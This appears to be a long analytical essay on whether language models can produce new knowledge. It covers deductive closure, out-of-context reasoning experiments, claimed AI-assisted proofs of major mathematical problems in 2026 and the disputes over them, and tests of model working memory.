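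D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, disputed that last point. They noted that no program can decide every question in the logic of "all" and "some", and that there is probably no fast method even for "and", "or" and "not". If the conclusions carried no information, it would be odd that they are so hard to find. They attributed the difficulty to what they call virtual information. Reasoning by cases illustrates this. Suppose that either the gates are open or the dam has burst, and that the river floods in both cases. To conclude that the river floods, a reasoner has to suppose each case in turn without knowing that it is true. If a logic forbids such suppositions, a program can check its inferences in time that grows only with the square of the problem's size. Each level of suppositions inside other suppositions increases that time. With no limit on depth,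 a problem with 30 yes-or-no statements can require checking up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, D'Agostino (2013) describes the perfect logician as a limit that real reasoners can approach as their computing resources grow. On this view, deductions can be ranked by difficulty rather than judged by whether the conclusion follows.

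The computer scientist Hector Levesque drew a related distinction in 1984 between explicit beliefs, which a reasoner holds, and implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. In his logic, someone can explicitly hold two contradictory beliefs without explicitly believing everything else. The distinction clearly matters for language models. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had models write out what their own text implied or contradicted, judge which of these statements were correct, and train on those. When the models started from trusted documents, their accuracy on three sets of test questions improved by 3% to 26%. Even when a model started only from its own text, its accuracy at checking facts rose by 12% on one set. The models had evidently not drawn many of the conclusions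 their existing knowledge supported.

In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2024) explains why drawing conclusions from what one already knows counts as learning. Someone may know that it is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, yet still drive towards it until they put the two facts together. Similarly, people adding XLVII and XIX usually rewrite them as 47 and 19 first, which makes the same numbers much easier to add. In one of Lombrozo's examples, GPT-4 denied that 420 is 60% of 700, worked out 0.60 × 700 = 420 while explaining itself, and corrected its answer. Lombrozo argues that any mind with limited time and memory has to learn this way, because its beliefs have endless implications and it can't know in advance which ones it will need.

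### Closure, support and reachable outputs

Three limits are easy to confuse: the closure of the training text, meaning everything that follows from it; the support of the trained model, meaning every output it gives nonzero probability; and the set of outputs the model can reach. They exclude quite different things.

A model's support, the set of texts it gives nonzero probability, includes almost every text. It contains both "White can force a win in chess" and "White can't force a win in chess", though only one follows from the rules. The reachable outputs may include false statements, which don't follow from any true premises, and may exclude a valid proof thousands of steps long.

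Writing a statement is also much easier than showing that it is true. Any model can produce both sentences about chess, and it has a 50% chance of guessing the true one. When people ask whether a model can find something new, they usually mean whether it can produce a claim together with a good reason to believe it, which for a theorem is a proof.

Training also limits a model in ways that its design does not. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chains of thought, in which the model can read everything it has written so far, with a method that solves each subtask in a separate context. A model using ordinary chains of thought can represent the right rule, which is to use only what the subtask needs. But training favors the simpler of two rules that fit the data, and the simpler one may be a shortcut that relies on the surrounding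 text. For example, a model might get a subtotal right only because the same phrase always comes before it. The shortcut fails when the surrounding text changes.

### Five kinds of novelty

Whether a model can produce something new depends a lot on what kind of thing it is.

| New item | Does it follow from the existing text? | Main difficulty | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard theorem | Yes | Finding a long proof | A proof |
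| Definition | It adds no theorems in the old vocabulary | Picking a useful one | Shorter proofs, wider use |
| Independent axiom | No | Choosing between rivals | Its consequences |
| Generalisation from cases | No, but the cases may favour it | Many rules fit the same cases | New cases |
| Measurement | Only if known laws and facts already fix the value | Access to the thing itself | An instrument |

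**Definitions** in logic are only abbreviations. Anyone can remove a definition by writing out what it stands for, and it proves nothing about the old terms that they couldn't prove before. But definitions can shorten proofs enormously. If each of 20 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last one in full takes 2²⁰ copies of the original term, more than a million, so a proof of a few lines could be too long to write without them. Good definitions therefore extend a model's reachable outputs while leaving the closure essentially unchanged. The closure doesn't show which of the infinitely many possible definitions are worth having.

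An axiom is new when the existing axioms neither prove nor refute it. If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is new in this sense. A model can write down such an axiom in a few tokens, so getting beyond what follows from the existing axioms is easy. Justifying the axiom is much harder, and mathematicians haven't agreed on whether to accept the continuum hypothesis.

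Demski's second ceiling concerns **generalisations**. The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits the rule 2ⁿ, which gives 16 next, but it also fits *n*² − *n* + 2, which gives 14. Infinitely many other rules fit too, so a learner needs a preference among them, such as for simpler rules, and the three numbers don't supply one. Inductive closure is also not a closure in Tarski's sense, because adding data can remove a conclusion. A hundred white swans support the conclusion that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. If a system treats its own generalisations as data for the next round, as Demski proposed, its errors compound. If each round is right 80% of the time when the rounds before it are right, all three of the first three rounds are right about half the time.

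Existing theory and observations fix the values of some **measurements** but not others. The date of the next solar eclipse follows from the laws of motion and past observations. The mass of the Higgs boson didn't follow from physicists' theory of elementary particles, so experiments at CERN had to measure it, and they found it to be about 133 times the mass of a proton. A program that printed random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would probably print 133 at least once in 1,000 tries, but it couldn't identify 133 as the correct value.

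### What an outside check adds

A system can use a check to keep right answers and discard wrong ones, but some checks add more information than others. A proof checker is a program that applies fixed rules of inference to each line of a formal proof. Those rules are already in the training text, so the checker's result also follows from the text, and a sufficiently careful model could reach it alone. The checker's benefit is greater reliability. Suppose that 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and that when the model reviews its own work, it accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about one in six of the accepted proofs is then correct. With a proof checker, all of them are, and the model can make thousands of attempts without anyone reading the failures. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to prove.

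An experiment adds information that a model could not have derived from its training data, however carefully it reasoned. If a laboratory measures the melting point of a new compound and the result is put in the model's context, the model can combine it with known chemistry to reach conclusions that may be entirely new. Running a computer program can also add new information. Its output usually follows from the code and the rules of the language, as a theorem follows from axioms, but its running time depends on the machine and has to be measured.

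A model is therefore limited to what follows from its training text only if it gets no outside input. An agent that reads new documents, runs tests and sees the results keeps adding premises. What it can find then depends on which experiments it can run and whether it chooses informative ones.

### Stating a rule that no document contains

Demski's evidence for inductive closure came from an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned these models on thousands of short documents, each giving one piece of evidence about something that no document stated. They then asked the models about it directly, with none of the documents in the prompt and no chain of thought.

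In one task, the training documents gave distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but the documents never said so. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included small errors so that they wouldn't match figures the model might have memorised. After training on about 5,000 documents for each of five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about a hidden city's typical food, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

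In another task, each document showed a function with a meaningless name, one input and the resulting output. After training on such documents for 19 arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could write correct code for most of the simple ones, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. It also managed unusual ones, such as adding 883, but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It was only slightly better than the baseline at combining two of the functions.

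A model that often answers "adds 14" whatever the question would sometimes be right by luck, so the researchers set a baseline by counting how often the same answer came up when they asked about the wrong functions. The models beat such baselines in all five tasks. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after training, which suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training rather than while answering. The models weren't allowed a chain of thought in this comparison either, so it doesn't show how well a model could do by reasoning about the documents in writing.

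Not all the tasks needed induction. Exact distances to two cities generally leave two possible points on a globe, and a third distance picks one, so the position follows from geometry. In another task, the models learned hidden values of 0 or 1 from statements about whether sums of them were odd or even. If *X*₁ + *X*₂ is odd, *X*₂ + *X*₃ is even and *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ is odd, then *X*₃ = 0, *X*₂ = 0 and *X*₁ = 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. In both tasks the models recovered conclusions that follow deductively from scattered premises. The tasks with functions and biased coins did require generalising. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, a learner needs at least 122 flips, and each training document showed only a few.

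Some results were poor. One task mixed two functions without naming either, and GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did badly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks it was tested on.

### Had the models already learned the concept?

Benson-Tilsen accepted the results but not Demski's reading of them. He thought the models had attached a new label to "already existing mental elements", which he considered the unimportant part of forming a concept. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and division before the experiment, and only had to connect Paris to "City 50337" and division to a string of random letters. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he had argued that a model's concepts can combine to give new deductions but don't grow or change to fit new situations, as human concepts do. Demski answered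 that critics who define the limits of models by whatever they can't yet do risk mistaking unfinished work for a fundamental barrier.

Later work on the models' activations partly supports Benson-Tilsen. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tasks with Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 and added two about risky and safe choices. They found that the further training often amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at a single layer. When they trained only such a vector and left the weights unchanged, the model did as well or better on most of the tests. For a model that had learned to make safe choices, the tokens closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They suggest that the base model already represents the concept and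 uses it in many situations, so pushing the activations towards it changes the model's behavior in all of them.

The details fit the label account less well. If training had simply taught the model that a codename means London, the vector should resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename. It barely did, and repeating the training gave quite different vectors each time. A model also seems unlikely to have a ready-made concept of adding 883. It probably has to combine its concepts of addition and the number 883.

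If combining counts as forming a new concept, the models can do it to a small extent. If it doesn't, Benson-Tilsen needs to say what would, since every definition in mathematics combines existing terms. His better argument is about how much a model can combine at once. One could test this by training a model on cases of rules that take two, four or eight known operations to state, and measuring how many operations a rule can have before the model fails to state it. The results so far suggest that the limit would be low. GPT-3.5 did well on functions with one operation and worse on those with two. *MatheMagic* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on eight alterations to the rules of mathematics and tested it on another. The model succeeded on a new alteration only when the rule was exceptionally simple.

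However, the ability doesn't seem to be limited to cities and functions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on insecure code could say that their code was insecure, although nobody had told them so. Lombrozo describes something similar in children. A child may check inside their shoes only because their parents do. If someone asks why, the child may answer that they are looking for spiders, and so learn the reason for a habit they had copied. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies the models' self-descriptions as induction and distinguishes them from abduction, in which a model uses facts it learned earlier to explain new training examples. An example of abduction is that models absorb more from sources that their earlier training showed to be reliable.

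When the evidence is in the prompt, newer models also find rules, but they often use them poorly. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests this with text games whose rules players must discover. Across models and games, the ability to state a rule correlated only moderately with efficient play (0.54, compared with 0.85 for people). Some models may have succeeded by copying earlier examples without finding a rule. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models can infer a hidden layout, such as points along a line, and then use it in a new task. Leading reasoning models did better than most open-weight models but still didn't fully solve the task.

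### Discovery without a record

Benson-Tilsen's other argument, that text doesn't show how people discover things, is more persuasive about next-token training than about reinforcement training. Gandhi and colleagues made much the same point about search, noting that most training text leaves out the failed attempts. Reinforcement training doesn't need a record of how people solved a problem. R1-Zero generated its own false starts, and the training rewarded the attempts that reached correct answers.

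That answer works only where something can score the result. Benson-Tilsen observed that the tests used to develop AI systems tend to be short, clearly scored and similar to one another, and contrasted this with evolution, which selects for what works over a whole lifetime. It may take years to see that a definition is good, and no automatic check can score it when a model proposes it. Rewards for solved problems might still teach a model to form useful definitions on the way to a proof. Demski expected this because he thought that models would at some point have to invent new abstractions in their chains of thought to keep improving at proofs.

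Benson-Tilsen predicted that within the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own or come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as the ones people invent. A machine's proof of an open conjecture would count against the forecast about concepts only if the proof introduced an idea that mathematicians went on to use elsewhere.

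## Have AI systems found anything new?

Between May and November 2026, people working with AI systems announced proofs for some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A result counts as a discovery by an AI system only if it passes four tests:

- It is correct, and people other than its discoverers can confirm this.
- Nobody had already published it.
- It did not reach the system through the conversations or drafts of users who were working on the same problem.
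- We know what the system contributed and what its operators did.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of the papers, so the search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

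Correctness has become the easiest thing to test in mathematics because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language, and checked by a small program called the kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

### The Navier–Stokes result

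The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂**u**/∂t + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0

where **u** is the velocity, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (the friction inside the fluid) and **f** any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement allows four answers. Statements A and B say that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, and C and D say that a flow with a smooth force can break down.

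On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the official problem description, found by an unreleased model, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, and the solution describing its motion blows up in finite time.

The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and calculate the force it would need, but normally that force becomes infinite too. OpenAI's agents found a flow in which the growing terms cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if the region's width halves in every direction while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy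 per unit of volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves.

OpenAI started the project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and gave different groups different versions of each. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and found a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also used Codex, its programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

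The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 780,000 for every token in the 166-page manuscript, assuming roughly 1,000 tokens per page.

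OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved the agents and arranged the exchange of ideas, but OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents. The division of labour is therefore fairly clear, but only by OpenAI's account.

### Earlier work and the dispute over user data

The agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of using a smooth force to produce a blow-up, and OpenAI's manuscript places its construction in that line of work. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, took up the approach about a year earlier. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude and Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*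 (2026) that they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later.

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's project was about this work. Buckmaster published the Euler result the night before OpenAI's announcement, along with a statement about his dealings with the company. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. Buckmaster says he was told that the model didn't look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training.

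OpenAI said in its announcement that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Such data can still contain a mathematical idea. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training".

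Several facts are consistent with either side's account:

- OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the one the pair were using, as Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports. But both methods descend from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the official problem explicitly allows a force.
- OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, after the pair's breakthrough. The timing therefore doesn't rule out an influence, but it isn't evidence of one either.
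- OpenAI may train on the content of personal accounts unless the user opts out, as Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, explains. Buckmaster himself says he has no evidence that OpenAI used his data.

The Euler result is better evidence of what the model could do by itself. The pair had used a force, while OpenAI's agents found a blow-up without one. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents' method was totally different. If he is right, the agents can't have copied that proof from the pair's drafts.

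The Navier–Stokes result passes the test of prior publication, since nobody had published a blow-up for these equations. Whether it passes the user-data test depends on OpenAI's investigation of itself. An outsider would need the training data and the agents' logs to confirm the conclusion. OpenAI also learned from the rumour, not from its agents, that a breakthrough was close and worth spending millions of dollars on.

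### What the Lean check covers

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that OpenAI's Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. The 166-page manuscript could still be wrong, because the Lean code may prove the theorem in another way.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example of this problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this that factored *p* as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, although the original argument was wrong.

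Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean proof. One lemma in the manuscript controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, an estimate and the argument for it both differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the manuscript is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore trust the theorem, but they have to check the manuscript's argument by hand if they want to use its ideas.

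As of December 2026, the Clay Institute has not awarded a prize for the problem. It said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no proof from 2026 can qualify before 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blow-up with no outside force. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, but nobody can fully check it until they release a file of numerical data that a key step depends on.

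### What mathematicians made of it

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, though he expected it to help the field after serious rewriting. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians were still not seeing "the kind of leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University was amazed by the feat but said the agents had followed a programme that other mathematicians had developed over many years.

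Others were more impressed by its power. Steven Strogatz of Cornell said that AI systems could easily solve the problems that mathematicians find interesting, if they chose to study them. Terence Tao of UCLA said he was "completely overwhelmed with an existential crisis in my field". He thought that the way OpenAI solved the problem had deprived mathematicians of insights and collaborations. He and Maynard were among 25 Fields medallists who signed a letter of warning.

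These judgements are mostly compatible. Strogatz and Tao discussed the ability to solve problems, Maynard what people learn from the solutions, and Abouzaid the invention of concepts. The Navier–Stokes result is a hard theorem that follows from the accepted axioms, and the achievement was to find the derivation. It also includes a construction, the vortex, that nobody had described before. Abouzaid's verdict is harder to confirm, because a proof that nobody fully understands could contain a useful idea that nobody has noticed yet.

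A result from May 2026 comes closer to meeting Benson-Tilsen's demand for ideas that mathematicians use elsewhere. While testing an unreleased model, OpenAI obtained a disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this work has already inspired further developments in both fields. Other mathematicians' papers can confirm or refute the company's assessment over time.

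### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros other than the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on have a real part of ½. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. One team later compressed the code to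 about 76,000 lines, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026).

The proof easily passes the correctness test, and Alpöge's account gives some idea of how much he and Claude each contributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes him choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and outsiders can't yet compare his account with a record of the sessions.

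Hours later, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, announced a rival proof. He had written a 900-page draft without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports. His draft still had gaps, so Alpöge's proof was the first complete one.

It is too early to say whether the proof contains new concepts. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians were "pretty sure" that the hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If he was right, the proof's 17 million lines should contain one or the other. Alpöge, however, thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects a simpler argument to make most of his own unnecessary. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are now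 two different things. Mathematicians will be able to judge the proof's ideas once Alpöge writes the argument out properly, as he has promised.

### Hundreds of results, and thousands of attempts

A list of successes is weak evidence of a system's ability unless we know how many problems it failed to solve. The programmer Simon Willison made this point in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), about ten proofs that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. The company reported what the solutions cost but not how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

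In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers about one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for roughly 9% of the problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

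Many of these results are less certain than the Navier–Stokes theorem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. The advisory group of mathematicians it consulted on the release has not endorsed the results. OpenAI also withheld the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until people can reproduce the result.

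One manuscript's headline claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, so the later Lean check of Alpöge's proof also establishes the claim, though it doesn't show that the manuscript's own argument is correct.

OpenAI handled another result differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, matches the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist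 Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The committee withheld the 1,147-page written proof and said it did not claim to fully understand it. This theorem is also new and probably correct, but people outside the committee can't yet look for new ideas in the proof.

### From move 37 to AlphaEvolve

AI systems had found new things before 2026, mostly where a program could score each attempt. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators. DeepMind's network for predicting human moves gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search rated it highly. The move was a new strategy, although its value follows from the rules of Go, and AlphaGo could only estimate that value.

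DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) paired a language model with an exact evaluator. The model wrote short programs, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the best ones went into the prompt for the next round. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the best known set had 496. The answer is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to confirm for each of the 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set.

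AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same loop to longer programs with stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices, so applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

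FunSearch and AlphaEvolve discovered sets of points and methods of calculation that were better than any known before. Both relied heavily on an evaluator, which researchers wrote for each problem by turning the problem into a score. The systems used these scores to identify which failed attempts were closest to success. Lean can check a proof of almost any theorem, but it doesn't score how close a failed proof is to being correct. That may be why OpenAI used Codex in the Navier–Stokes project to pick out and share the agents' best ideas.

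### Discoveries without a proof checker

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean, so, as Hindustan Times points out, software can't certify an answer in medicine or materials science that nobody can explain. It is also harder to separate a system's contribution from its users', for example when a laboratory gives a language model its unpublished measurements of how an enzyme behaves and the model proposes what the enzyme does.

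In this example, the laboratory made the measurements, and the model at most drew an inference from them. That inference could still be useful, but it would be a much smaller discovery than working out the enzyme's function without the laboratory's results.

The Navier–Stokes dispute raises the same problem about users' unpublished work, but mathematicians can confirm the theorem without knowing where its ideas came from. Confirming the enzyme claim takes further experiments, and even a successful repeat would show only that the claim is true. To find out what the model added, someone would have to compare its conclusions with what the laboratory told it, and check whether the laboratory's findings were also in its training data.

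## What does working memory contribute?

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote far more than any model can read at once, so OpenAI had to select the useful ideas and pass them on. A person solving a problem in their head faces the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. To multiply 17 by 6, most people work out 60, remember it while they work out 42, then add the two.

In 1974, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory that separates storage from control. Two short-term stores each hold a little information, one for words and sounds and the other for images and positions. A controller, the central executive, directs attention and operates on what the stores contain. In the multiplication, a store holds the 60 while the controller selects 7 × 6 as the next step, and the controller discards the 60 once the total is ready.

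Psychologists measure storage with simple span tests, in which people repeat a list of digits and typically manage about seven. Complex span tests also test control, because people have to remember items while doing something else, such as checking an equation before each new digit. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that working memory correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One explanation is that a larger store lets people consider more alternatives, which fits Johnson-Laird's finding that people do worse as the number of possibilities grows. Another is that memory tests and reasoning problems both depend on controlling attention. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters for language models, which have an enormous store and an unusual kind of control.

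### Keeping track of a comparison

In the earlier four-in-a-row example, the opponent's reply cuts the value of move A from 5 points to −3, which makes move B the better choice. While examining B, the player has to remember the goal, the current line of play, and move A with its updated value. A player who recalls 5 instead of −3 will choose the wrong move, however much they can hold in working memory.

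A language model can keep this information as text in its context window. It can also keep some in its activations, but later tokens can't revise the activations of earlier ones. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier tokens, controls how the model uses this information.

| What the player needs | Where a language model keeps it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Instructions at the start of the context | The harness may cut them when the text gets too long |
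| The current line | The latest text, plus activations | Later steps may lose anything left unwritten |
| The moves set aside | Earlier text | Attention has to find them among thousands of tokens |
| Their values | Written verdicts, if the model wrote any | The old value stays in the text beside the new one |

The last problem is that a model can only add to its chain of thought. It can write that A is now worth −3, but it can't erase the 5, so attention has to pick the right number every time the model uses A's value. This may be one reason why the models Chen and colleagues studied chose as if they had never looked past the first move, although nobody has tested that explanation.

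### Holding a number without writing it down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested whether models can hold information that appears nowhere in their context. They argue that ordinary memory tests don't show whether a model can do this, because it can look back at the text. They tested 17 models on a guessing game and some of those models on two other games.

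In the guessing game, a user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and a prewritten reply confirms that it has one. The researchers asked whether the number was 1 in 200 separate runs, then did the same for each number from 2 to 10. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" should add up to about 1, whatever the range. Seven models never said yes in 2,000 runs. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.085, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.005 when it was 1 to 40.

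A total near 1 doesn't prove much either, since a model that answered yes to each number 10% of the time would reach it without holding any number. Next-token training would be expected to produce many "no" answers, because any single guess at an unknown number is probably wrong. The text before the question was also the same in every run, so the activations were too, and any number held in them would have been the same each time. When models did answer yes, it was usually to 7, which could be a number they held or just a reflection of the common human preference for 7.

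In the second game, the model imagines an object and answers up to 250 questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 27 of 200 trials, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed every time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models check new answers against their earlier ones because they have no imagined object to consult. Their control experiment weakens this conclusion. When they named the object in every question, so that the model had nothing to hold in working memory, GPT-4o still failed 158 trials, compared with 173 before. If errors occur at a constant rate, one inconsistent answer in about 125 would produce the original result. Most of the failures probably come from small misjudgments of size and weight that add up over a long game.

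In the third game, a number trick, the model thinks of four numbers, repeats them to make eight, sets one aside, and then moves and removes others until one is left. The steps guarantee that the last number equals the one set aside. Without written steps, models named two equal numbers in 0% to 26% of 150 trials. Reasoning models, which write steps first, did better. DeepSeek-R1 was always right, OpenAI's o3-mini was right 96.7% of the time, and o4-mini was right 36% of the time. A correct answer doesn't always show that the model tracked the numbers, because a model can pass by saying 7 twice. Two-thirds of o1-mini's correct answers involved a 7.

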